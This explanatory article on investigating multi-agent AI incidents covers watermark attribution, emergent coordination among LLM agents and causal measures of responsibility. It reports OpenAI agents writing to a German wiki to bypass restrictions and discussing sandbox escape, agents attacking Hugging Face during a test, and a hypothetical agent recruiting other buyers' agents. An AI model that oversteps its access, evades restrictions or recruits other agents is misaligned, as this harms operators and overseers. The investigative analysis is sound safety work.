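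Nian and colleagues did not test paraphrased text, but its effect can be roughly estimated from their settings. In their tests the shuffle depended on one preceding token, so a token keeps its value only if it and the token before it both survive. If a paraphraser replaces each token independently with probability p, (1 − p)² of the tokens keep their values. At p = 30%, that is about half, and the investigator would need about four times as much text to separate the signal from chance equally well. If B's model rewrites A's post completely, the new text will carry B's signal, which correctly identifies who produced the words but hides that the request came from A.

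Short messages are a problem even without paraphrase. A's post asking the others to hold their orders might not fill a single 64-token window.

The method also depends on cooperation. An operator can leave the signal out, or frame another company's agent if it has that agent's key. The software picks the best match among the agents whose keys it has. It may therefore attribute an unmarked agent's text to an innocent one unless the investigator sets a minimum score. All five buyers would have to use the method and entrust their keys to somebody neutral. A single operator could arrange this for a team of its own agents much more easily than a message board could for competing companies.

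### Tracing the wiki posts to OpenAI

Researchers studying the German wiki had no watermarks, signatures or internal logs. They found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Roughly 17,000 were on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the rest were on other open sites.

About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*), but anyone could have chosen such a name. The network addresses are better evidence because the agents did not write them. SiliconANGLE reported that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, although Azure has many customers besides OpenAI. The researchers also found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's service for fetching web pages, according to eSecurity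 Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

On 21 June, addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki the way a person would. The agents' edits stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably discovered the posts and intervened. The timing alone doesn't prove this, since a moderator was deleting the agents' pages during the same week. Still, the combined evidence pointed strongly to OpenAI. A prankster could have faked the names, but would have had much more trouble also producing visits from the company's network.

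OpenAI confirmed on 5 September, the day after the study appeared, that its agents were involved. Its statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints in full, described the "wiki incident" as one in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites". OpenAI said it had considered the incident a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways their developers did not intend, and similar to cases it had already published. It promised a framework for reporting such incidents.

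Nolan noted that the statement left out when OpenAI had learned of the edits. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company but would not give the date. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered the agents' efforts to tamper with the wiki a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext.

### A separate group from the Hugging Face attackers

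Von Arx and colleagues believe the wiki agents were probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July. The wiki agents were answering timed lookup questions, and OpenAI let them read the web but not write to it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test without authorised internet access and exchanged messages through a file-sharing service at OpenAI. The experiments that led to the attack began on 8 July, according to Redwood Research, after the wiki edits had ended.

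The dates do not separate the groups completely. Agents at OpenAI began exchanging messages internally on 12 May, before the first successful edit to DSEwiki on 24 May. The groups could also have shared a model despite having different tasks. "Separate" therefore describes only the runs and their tasks, since the two groups may have had similar training.

The wiki agents' own labels suggest that their task was not a test of hacking ability, though Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) said it probably was. One page was called "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5", which fits a lookup of US statistics. In *The Great Escape*, Fetterman (2026) recommends that investigators use such labels as clues to how a group of agents divided its work.

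### What outsiders could not establish

The study traced the posts to an operator but not to the instruction that started them. Von Arx and colleagues did not know the exact wording of the agents' task, or whether it was part of training or testing. They also lacked the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that this text can help identify the causes of an incident, and recommends what information developers should keep and give to investigators on request. OpenAI did share over a thousand unredacted transcripts with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

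The wiki's public pages show much of what OpenAI's agents wrote in 2026, but they do not include the instructions, the lost edits or a record of what each agent read. Fetterman describes the agents' activity that year as "fully traceable through public records", which is too strong a claim for the wiki.

Outsiders have had less success elsewhere. Volunteers in an online group called Swarmchasers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites by 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds were a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company.

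A website's owner can often do better because it can see its visitors' network addresses. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation reported on its own investigation and attributed several attempts to edit Wikipedia to OpenAI's agents (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Other agents had taken notes about their tasks on a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts, and it described those agents only as "likely operated by OpenAI".

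## Telling recruitment apart from coincidence

Suppose the investigator now has the five companies' logs and knows who wrote every post on the board. B, C, D and E all held their orders, but the logs don't show which of them would have placed an order if A had never posted.

People assign responsibility differently depending on whether someone influenced others or acted independently. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, in *Responsibility for influencing others*, showed 50 people a series of votes in a five-member club and asked how responsible each member on the winning side was for the result. Members who knew that others could see their vote averaged 8.34 out of 10. Those who influenced others without knowing it averaged 7.90, and those who voted independently averaged 7.57, although every member had cast one vote.

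### Building an influence graph

An influence graph shows events as points and draws an arrow wherever one event could have affected another. The rule for drawing the arrows comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who in 1978 defined "happened before" for programs that share no clock. Event x happened before event y in any of these cases:

- The same program did x and then y.
- In x a program sent a message, and in y another program received it.
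- A chain of such steps leads from x to y.

If neither event happened before the other, Lamport calls them concurrent, whatever times the logs give.

To build the graph, the investigator lists each agent's events in order and draws an arrow from each post to every read event that names it. The investigator then compares the agent's plan just before each read with its plan just after, and marks the read if the plan changed. If B had planned to order at noon and D at two o'clock, the graph would look like this, with an asterisk for each change of plan:

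```
instruction 1 → A writes post 17
             → B reads post 17 * → B holds → B writes post 18
             → D reads post 18 * → D holds

E holds
```

If C's last saved plan had already been to wait until Monday, C's read of post 17 would get an arrow but no asterisk.

The plans can come from logged planning steps, pending orders, or the model's chain of thought. A change of plan right after a read is better evidence than the read alone, but it doesn't show which text caused the change. If B read forty posts and a price notice in one step, any of them could have changed its plan.

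The graph is most useful for ruling things out. No path leads from post 17 to E's hold, so A can't have influenced E unless a channel is missing from the logs.

### Exposure without influence

An agent can read and even answer a message without changing what it does. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network with about 2.6 million AI agents. They tested whether agents that commented on a post went on to write more like it, and found no measurable effect compared with a random baseline. They attributed the small remaining similarities to shared events. They measured the meaning of the agents' later posts, so they could have missed an agent that did what a post asked once and then returned to its usual subjects.

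In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in because they thought the shared work was useful and wanted to help their "peers", according to Wijk and colleagues. These results differ so much that an investigator can't apply a typical rate of influence from another case to the purchasing agents.

### The same idea or the same event

Agents built on the same model may reach the same decision independently. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports tests on groups of four agents that could not communicate. Each agent chose whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best when about a third of its members took part. The prompt also included a random 32-character identifier unrelated to the task.

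When each agent had its own identifier, groups did about as well as if their members had chosen at random. When all four agents shared an identifier, 91% of groups using the model GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those using Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous. If the agents had chosen independently, 19% and 22% would have been. The agents behaved as if they had read the identifier as a number and taken part only if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. Under that rule, all four agents take part if their identifier begins with 2, and none do if it begins with 9. Telling the agents to choose at random and independently reduced the effect, but 61% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were still unanimous.

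Five purchasing agents could start acting alike because they all received the same offer number from a supplier. An investigator should therefore compare all of the agents' inputs, including fields that look irrelevant.

Using different models helps only partly. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often separately run agents made the same mistakes on forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different models. If every pair among N agents has correlation ρ, together they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

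N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten agents, that is 1.4 if they share a model and 2.2 if they use different models. So ten agents holding their orders on the same morning is much weaker evidence of an agreement than ten unrelated people doing the same.

Agents may also match each other on purpose without exchanging messages. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes built-in similarity from this strategic kind, in which an agent predicts what the others are likely to choose. Models were far better than people at picking the same action as a partner, and far worse at deliberately picking a different one.

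Similar wording is also weak evidence of recruitment. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and reported that they formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this, having found one dominant image and many rarer ones. It also showed that 20–32% of answers expressing different ideas still passed the original study's similarity threshold because they answered the same prompt. Either way, two posts can sound alike without one having influenced the other, so an investigator should compare them with posts that agents wrote on the same task without seeing each other's work.

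That comparison depends on the baseline the analyst chooses for what independent agents would do. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) found that changing the baseline can make estimates of excess agreement nearly disappear. An investigator should state the baseline and try more than one.

A common event can also make agents act together. If the supplier had announced at ten o'clock that prices would fall next week, every buyer would have had a good reason to wait. The investigator could check whether buyers that received the announcement but don't use the board waited just as often as those that do. If so, the post probably had little effect.

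### Why observation alone is not enough

The economist Charles Manski showed in 1993 that even plentiful data on who acted when generally can't separate these explanations. He called this the reflection problem, because someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, and doesn't know how mirrors work, can't tell which is making the other move.

A simple version uses averages. Let y be the number of days a company delays its order and x its days of stock, and let ȳ and x̄ be the averages for all the companies on the board. Suppose that:

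y = a + bȳ + cx̄ + dx

Here b measures how far companies copy each other's delays, and d the effect of a company's own stock. The number c measures the effect of the others' stock, since full warehouses elsewhere may suggest that prices will fall. Averaging the equation over the group, solving for ȳ and putting the result back in gives:

y = a/(1 − b) + [(c + bd)/(1 − b)]x̄ + dx

We can work out d and the number in square brackets from the data, but not b and c separately. If d is 1, the bracket equals 1 both when b = 0.5 and c = 0 and when b = 0 and c = 1. Companies copy each other in only one of these cases, but the records look the same in both.

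Manski considered influence from a group's average, while Shalizi and Thomas (2010) considered influence between connected individuals in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to form connections, and contagion is the spread of behaviour along those connections. Shalizi and Thomas proved that if an unrecorded trait affects both whom individuals connect with and how they behave, observation can't separate the two without strong assumptions, even with records of who was connected to whom and who acted first.

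Suppose some operators configure their agents to be cautious. Cautious agents prefer to read one another's posts, and they hold orders when the market is uncertain. Agent B holds its orders, and an hour later agent D, which reads B's posts, does the same. Because both agents are cautious, B's hold would predict D's even if D had ignored everything B wrote.

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that agents on Chirper, another social network for AI, already resembled the accounts they followed when they began following them. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes homophily (the tendency to connect with similar others) and shared surroundings as nearly universal in social networks and especially hard to correct for.

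Shalizi and Thomas' result means that researchers can tell recruitment from coincidence only if they record either every trait that affects behaviour or every trait that affects who connects with whom. Both are very difficult with people. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread, which matched users on 46 characteristics and might still have missed one that mattered.

An investigator of AI agents has some advantages here. Operators can hand over an agent's model version, system prompt and task, which explain much of its behavior. The board's software, rather than the agent, may also decide what the agent sees. If the board shows everyone the newest ten posts, whether an agent sees post 17 depends mostly on when it visits. Agents that visited just before post 17 dropped off the list should then be much like those that visited just after.

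Shalizi and Thomas also describe a check, devised by other researchers, that compares the suspected influencer with someone equally similar who could not have had any influence. For B, that could be an agent that has A's model and a similar task but posts on a board B never reads. If B's actions follow both agents' equally closely, similarity is the more likely explanation, but if they follow A's more closely, the difference is probably due to influence.

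### Agreement without a leader

A population can also converge without a leader, because its members influence one another. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game played by 24 agents. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions and was not told in any prompt that it belonged to a larger group.

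The whole population still settled on one letter. With three of the four models, this happened by round 15, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. No agent had proposed the winning letter to the group, so a search for the instruction that started it would find only the rules of the game.

Ashery and colleagues also found agreement that needed no interaction. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they converged on "A", which they already overwhelmingly preferred in their first move. When they could choose only Q or M, they had no significant preference at the start but developed one for M by their third interaction.

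Testing one agent alone would therefore be misleading. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) showed in simulations based on four models that interaction can strengthen or reverse the preference an agent has on its own, or create one where it had none. With one pair of words, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred one, but groups of six or more tended to agree on the other. If a lone copy of B places its order in a test, that doesn't prove A's post made the real B hold, because a group of buyers might have come to wait without A.

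In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied groups of up to 1,000 agents. They gave each agent one of two meaningless options, then picked one agent at a time, showed it what all the others had chosen, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

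For nearly all the models, one formula describes the probability that an agent picks the first option:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first option's share minus the second's, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At a 60–40 split, m is 0.2, so an agent with β = 1 picks the leading option about 60% of the time, and one with β = 3 about 77%. A group can agree quickly only if β is more than about half the natural logarithm of its size, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

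Because β usually falls as groups grow, most models have a group size limit, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. The university's announcement, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (AlphaGalileo), says the best models can coordinate up to 1,000 members. In the April 2025 version of the paper, the timing result for GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents comes from a single run. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the study shows that "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can already cooperate on complex tasks.

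*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limits to a failure of perception. In large groups, agents miss a narrow majority, but they recognise a 75–25 split at every group size tested. A large board therefore offers little protection once most of its visible posts favour holding.

In an influence graph of such a group, arrows run from nearly every agent to nearly every other. Any set of posts has an earliest one, so an investigator who assumes that the first post led to the rest will always find an agent to blame, even when none recruited the others.

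### Committed minorities

A few agents that never change their position can move a whole group. Once a population in the naming game had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. The share needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. In the 48-agent groups they used for Llama 3 70B, 2% is one agent. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their less favoured letter switched without any added agents, so a sudden reversal doesn't prove somebody planned it.

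The instigators may also be gone by the time anyone looks. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They added a second number, h, to the formula for an agent's own bias:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

When β is large and h is small, a group can get stuck on an opinion its members would not otherwise favour. In one test, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and changed the group's opinion on a question about gender, and the new opinion persisted after they left. On renewable energy, where the agents' own bias was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change. For some opinions, a stubborn minority of under 10% was enough to sway the group.

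Agents respond to the opinions they see, so an agent that posts thirty times, or under several names, effectively counts as more than one. To look for a committed minority, an investigator needs the board's full history and a count of the posts each agent wrote under any name. In the influence graph, a committed agent would have many arrows leading out and no asterisks on its own reads, because nothing it reads changes its plan.

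### The probability that a reader held because of the post

With enough agents, an investigator can estimate how often a post changed what an agent did. Suppose the board has 80 purchasing agents. Of the 40 that read A's post, 30 held their orders, while 10 of the 40 comparable agents that did not read it also held.

The second group suggests that 10 of the 40 readers would have held anyway. The post then accounts for the other 20 of the 30 readers that held. If p₁ is the share of readers that held and p₀ the share of non-readers, the probability that a given reader that held did so because of the post is:

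(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 2/3

The calculation assumes that without the post, the readers would have held as often as the non-readers did. It also assumes that the post did not discourage any agent from holding. The table shows how the result changes if either assumption fails.

| Situation | Held because of the post | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions are true | 20 of 30 | 67% |
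| 20 of the 40 readers would have held anyway | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| The readers had fuller warehouses | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| The post put off 5 readers that would have held | 25 of 30 | 83% |

The warehouse case shows how a hidden difference between groups can mislead. Suppose 30 of the readers had full warehouses, but only 10 of the non-readers did. Among the non-readers, 7 of the 10 with full warehouses held, as did 3 of the 30 with low stock. At those rates, 21 of the readers with full warehouses and 1 of the readers with low stock would have held without the post, so only 8 holds could be attributed to it.

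An agent might be put off if it recognised A's request as a possible breach of competition law and ordered to avoid taking part. In the table's last row, 10 readers would have held without the post, but 5 of them ordered because of it, so only 5 of the 30 holds would have happened anyway. If the groups are comparable, ignoring agents that were put off can only make the two-thirds estimate too low.

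Indirect influence also raises p₀. D would count as a non-reader because it never read A's post, even though A's request reached it through B. If 4 of the 10 non-readers that held had done so because the request reached them indirectly, p₀ without A's post would have been 6 in 40, and the probability for readers would be 80%. The investigator can use the influence graph to identify these agents and leave them out of the comparison group.

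The two-thirds figure is also an estimate. With 40 agents in each group, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 81%, so the true figure could be below one half. That matters where a court must decide whether something is more likely than not. The interval also assumes that the agents chose independently. If the choices within each group had a correlation of just 0.1, 40 agents would provide about as much information as 8 independent ones, and the interval would be much wider.

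The result is also an average over all the readers that held. If B had an order ready to send at noon and cancelled it a minute after reading post 17, the probability for B is likely higher than two-thirds. If C had already decided to wait until Monday, the probability for C is close to zero.

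## Testing whether the instruction caused the outcome

Showing that B and C held their orders because of A's post, and that D held because of B's post, does not prove that the buyer's instruction stopped the production line. E was holding for separate reasons, and the supplier's software needed only three holds but got four.

To keep the timing simple, assume that the software counts the holds once, at the end of the day. If it had instead stopped the line at the third hold, the fourth hold would have made no difference.

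### The but-for test

A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. To apply the test, the investigator imagines that one event didn't happen, works out what everyone else would then have done, and checks whether the line would still have stopped.

| Taken away | Who still holds | Does the line stop? |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | E | No |
| A's post | E | No |
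| B's hold | C, E | No |
| C's hold | B, D, E | Yes |
| D's hold | B, C, E | Yes |
| E's hold | B, C, D | Yes |

The instruction and A's post are both but-for causes. So is B's hold, because D followed B and would not have held without it. The holds by C, D and E are not but-for causes. If any one of those three buyers had placed its order, the other three holds would still have stopped the line. This is called overdetermination, meaning that there were more contributions than the outcome needed.

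One more hold would have changed the result for B. If A had also had an order of its own and held it, removing B's hold would have left the holds by A, C and E. None of B, C, D or E would then be a but-for cause. The instruction still would be, because without it only E would have held.

The result also depends on what the investigator puts in the instruction's place. With no instruction, A does nothing. A narrower one, such as "Get the price down by Friday, but don't contact other buyers", would also have left only E holding, and this comparison highlights what the buyer left out. The investigator can also imagine the buyer giving the same words to a different agent. If that agent would have posted too, the choice of A made no difference. If it would have haggled with the supplier instead, the stoppage depended on A's behaviour as well as the instruction, and the investigator should look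 at how A's operator and developer set it up.

*Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more demanding comparison to analyse road accidents. It replaces a driver's action with the one that would have made an accident least likely, and assumes that everyone drives safely from then on. C might do worse by that standard than in the table, because a warning to the supplier might have kept the line running, even though placing its order would not have.

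### Structural equations and actual causes

For harder cases it helps to write the story down as a causal model. Each event gets a variable, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and an equation that shows what the event depends on. With I for the instruction and L for the stopped line, the supplier example becomes:

```
A = I      A posts if its buyer gives the instruction
B = A      B holds if A posts
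C = A      C holds if A posts
D = B      D holds if B holds and says so
E = 1      E holds in any case
L = 1 if B + C + D + E is at least 3, otherwise 0
```

These are structural equations. They work in one direction only, so setting B to 0 changes D but leaves A as it was.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, meaning the cause of one particular event and not of a general pattern. Their definition exists in an original version from 2001, an update from 2005 and a simpler one that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed. Under the 2015 version, which the next few paragraphs use, an event or set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

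1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There are some other variables (possibly none) such that, if they keep the values they actually had, changing X prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Without the last condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire.

Any single but-for cause is also an actual cause, so the instruction, A's post and B's hold all qualify. The holds by C, D and E do not qualify individually, but any two of them together do. If C and D had both placed their orders, for example, only B and E would have held. Halpern calls each hold in such a pair "part of a cause", so the investigator can describe C's role without treating it as decisive or irrelevant.

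This kind of judgement can change with the threshold for harm. In one of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it took 50, the companies are a cause only together. If it took 80, only the larger polluter is a cause, although the law would typically count the smaller one as contributing.

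### A backup post

Suppose there is a sixth company, also with no open order. Its agent, F, has a similar post ready for 10:04, an hour after A's, but cancels it on seeing that A has already made the request. If A had posted nothing, F's post would have been on the board when B opened it at 10:15. B and C would have held, and D would have followed B.

The instruction is no longer a but-for cause, because without it the line would have stopped anyway. Yet F's post never appeared, and every recruited agent was responding to A's, directly or through B. Philosophers call this preemption, which occurs when one cause produces the outcome before a backup can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have.

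The Halpern-Pearl definition handles this with its second condition. F actually posted nothing, so the investigator may keep F silent while removing the instruction. Then only E holds and the line keeps running, so the instruction is an actual cause. F's plan is not an actual cause, because removing it changes nothing, whichever other variables the investigator keeps fixed.

If F had posted anyway, and B and C had read both requests before deciding, the two posts would have overdetermined the outcome, so only the two together would be a cause.

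Keeping F silent can be challenged, because it means imagining that F has a post ready, sees no competing request and still does nothing. Holding a fact fixed in this way also gives a strange answer in another of Halpern's examples. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we imagine removing the antidote but keep the poison, the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival, even though the assassin wouldn't have added poison without the antidote.

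*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had already proposed combining the definition with a theory of what normally happens. Investigators can then disregard scenarios that are less normal than the real events, such as the assassin adding poison when there is no antidote. But F's unexplained silence is abnormal too. Applying this filter strictly could therefore reduce the instruction from a cause in its own right to part of a joint cause with F's plan.

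*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) defines causation for agents that react to one another. The test is whether each agent would have had the same information in the imagined scenario as it really had. A would have had the same information when it decided whether to post, but F would not, because A's post would be missing. So A's post is the cause, and F's silence is only a condition under which the investigator tests the effect of that post.

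Triantafyllou and colleagues found problems in the older definitions. When they corrected for these problems in a simulated card game, the players' degrees of responsibility changed by a total of up to 50% under one attribution method and up to 112% under another.

### Degrees of responsibility

A simple list of causes doesn't distinguish a vote won by 11–0 from one won by 6–5. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore measure how close each contribution came to being decisive:

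degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A contribution's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on that contribution. In a 6–5 vote, each winning voter has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before the outcome depended on any one voter, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. Something that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

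Chockler and Halpern use the original version of the definition, which lets the investigator imagine changes that did not happen. C's hold then counts as a cause by itself. In the supplier example without the backup, the degrees are:

- **The instruction, A's post and B's hold: 1.** The outcome already depends on each of them.
- **The holds by C, D and E: 1/2.** If E had ordered, for example, B, C and D would have made exactly three holds, and C's would have been decisive.

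With F's backup plan in place, A's degree of responsibility depends on which scenarios the investigator allows. If F may stay silent, A's degree remains 1, because F was silent in reality and so nothing else has to change. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that such a scenario may be unreasonable. If the investigator rules it out, they also have to remove F's plan. That counts as one change, so A's degree falls to 1/2.

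An agent could exploit this by preparing its own backup. Suppose A would have posted again an hour later if its first post had failed. Some versions of the measure would then cut A's degree to 1/2 because A was more persistent. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by not counting an agent's own later actions.

### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide a bill among the agents, which degrees of responsibility can't do directly because they don't add up to 1. It credits each agent with the difference it makes when it joins a group, averaged over every order in which the agents could join.

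This requires an assumption about the agents that have not yet joined. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) assumes that these agents do whatever makes the bad outcome least likely. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the cars had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which leaves 0.88 of the responsibility to divide between them. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first had the better chance of stopping.

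For the supplier, B and C hold only if A is in the group, and D holds only if B is in it too. The line stops once the group contains A, B and any two of C, D and E. Five agents can join in 120 different orders. C's joining stops the line only when C joins fourth, after A, B and one of D or E. This happens in 12 orders, so C's share is 12/120, as are D's and E's. A and B are equally necessary, so they split the other 84 orders evenly and get 42/120 each.

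The table compares these results with those for the version in which A also holds an order of its own.

| Agent | Degree | Shapley share | Degree if A also holds | Shapley share if A also holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 42/120 | 1 | 64/120 |
| B | 1 | 42/120 | 1/2 | 24/120 |
| C | 1/2 | 12/120 | 1/2 | 14/120 |
| D | 1/2 | 12/120 | 1/2 | 4/120 |
| E | 1/2 | 12/120 | 1/2 | 14/120 |

The measures disagree because the degree depends only on the easiest way to make an agent decisive, while the Shapley value depends on every way. When A also holds, B and C are each one change away from being decisive, so they have the same degree. But B brings D with it, so B is decisive in more of the orders. D's share is tiny because D makes the difference only when it joins A and B and no other agent is present.

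D's degree in that version also depends on how the investigator counts changes. It is 1/2, because the definition allows the investigator to take away A's part and keep B's hold as it was. C then drops out along with A, so D's hold matters after a single change. If the investigator could only take away holds one at a time, two would have to go before D's mattered, and D's degree would be 1/3.

Shapley shares are even more sensitive to which participants the investigator includes. If the investigator adds A's buyer as a sixth participant in the original example, the buyer, A and B get 4/15 each, and C, D and E get 1/15 each. The buyer and A together then have 53%, whereas A had 35% when it represented both. If the investigator adds F instead of the buyer, A and F get 1/12 each, although F never posted anything. An investigator who wants to use Shapley shares should therefore first establish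 which agents took part.

The number of calculations also grows quickly with the number of agents, because eighty agents can form more than 10²⁴ different groups. Niu and colleagues reduce the work by first picking out the agents that might be responsible. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) describes a search method that explores possible causes selectively.

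### Effects that pass through other agents

B contributed to the stoppage both by holding its own order and by leading D to hold. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) try to separate such effects. In one of their simulations, a clinician follows an AI system's recommendation and the treatment fails. Overriding the AI at that point would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. About 46% of the effect of overriding the AI came from what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and the rest from the change in the patient's condition.

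A's post would be easy to analyse this way. A had no order to hold, so its post could stop the line only through other agents' reactions.

B's hold is harder to assess. There would have been three holds if B had ordered and D had still held, and also if B had held and only D had ordered. B's own hold and its influence on D made no difference separately, but together they did. The formula of Triantafyllou and colleagues counts the other agents' reactions first, so here it would attribute the whole effect to B's own hold and none to its influence on D. Counting in the opposite order would reverse the answer. When two effects matter only in combination, reporting them together is more accurate.

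### What an agent could know and avoid

A person can cause harm without any reason to expect it. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility across the situations that the person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

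If A's buyer thought there was a 2% chance that the instruction would lead to a stoppage like this one, the buyer's degree of blame would be 0.02. But if A's manual warned that one in five such instructions ended this way, someone who thinks the buyer should have read the manual would use 0.2 instead. The formula doesn't determine which figure is right. Chockler and Halpern note that if a doctor doesn't know about a drug's well-documented side effects, a lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known.

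Other researchers assign responsibility based on who could have prevented the outcome. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani et al., 2019) holds a group responsible if it could have guaranteed a different result, given what its members knew, and no smaller group could have done so. It divides the responsibility using the Shapley value.

Judging responsibility by who could have prevented an outcome can give very different answers from a causal test. In one old puzzle, a man poisons a traveller's water, a second man empties the canteen without knowing about the poison, and the traveller dies of thirst. On a causal analysis, only the second man is responsible. Yazdanpanah and colleagues assign each man half the responsibility, because they could have saved the traveller only by acting together.

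Their method would assign A no responsibility in the supplier case. Any two of B, C, D and E could have kept the line running by placing their orders, whatever anyone else did. A could not have guaranteed this by staying silent, because the others could have held their orders without being asked. The four buyers' agents would each get a quarter of the responsibility, including E, which never read the board. Yazdanpanah and colleagues say they leave out communication between agents, so their method suits cases where agents act separately and is a poor fit for cases where one agent recruits others.

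*Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) distinguishes being able to prevent an outcome from "seeing to it", which means taking an action that makes it certain. If the four agents had all decided at the same time, no single agent could have prevented the stoppage, and no single agent's action would have made it certain. Naumov calls this a responsibility gap. If they decided one after another and could not change their minds, whichever held third made the stoppage certain. That agent might not have known it was third, and Naumov points out that it makes sense to hold an agent responsible for failing to prevent an outcome only if it knew which action would prevent it.

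### How people judge those who influence others

None of these formulas was designed to predict how people assign responsibility. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues described mentors who advised other club members before a vote. Participants rated the mentors' responsibility for the result at an average of 8.29 out of 10, compared with 7.32 for members who voted independently and 7.14 for those who had received advice.

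Mentors scored higher when everyone followed their advice (8.47) than when nobody did (7.86). Even the lower figure is above the average for independent voters, so participants may have been judging the attempt to influence others as well as its success.

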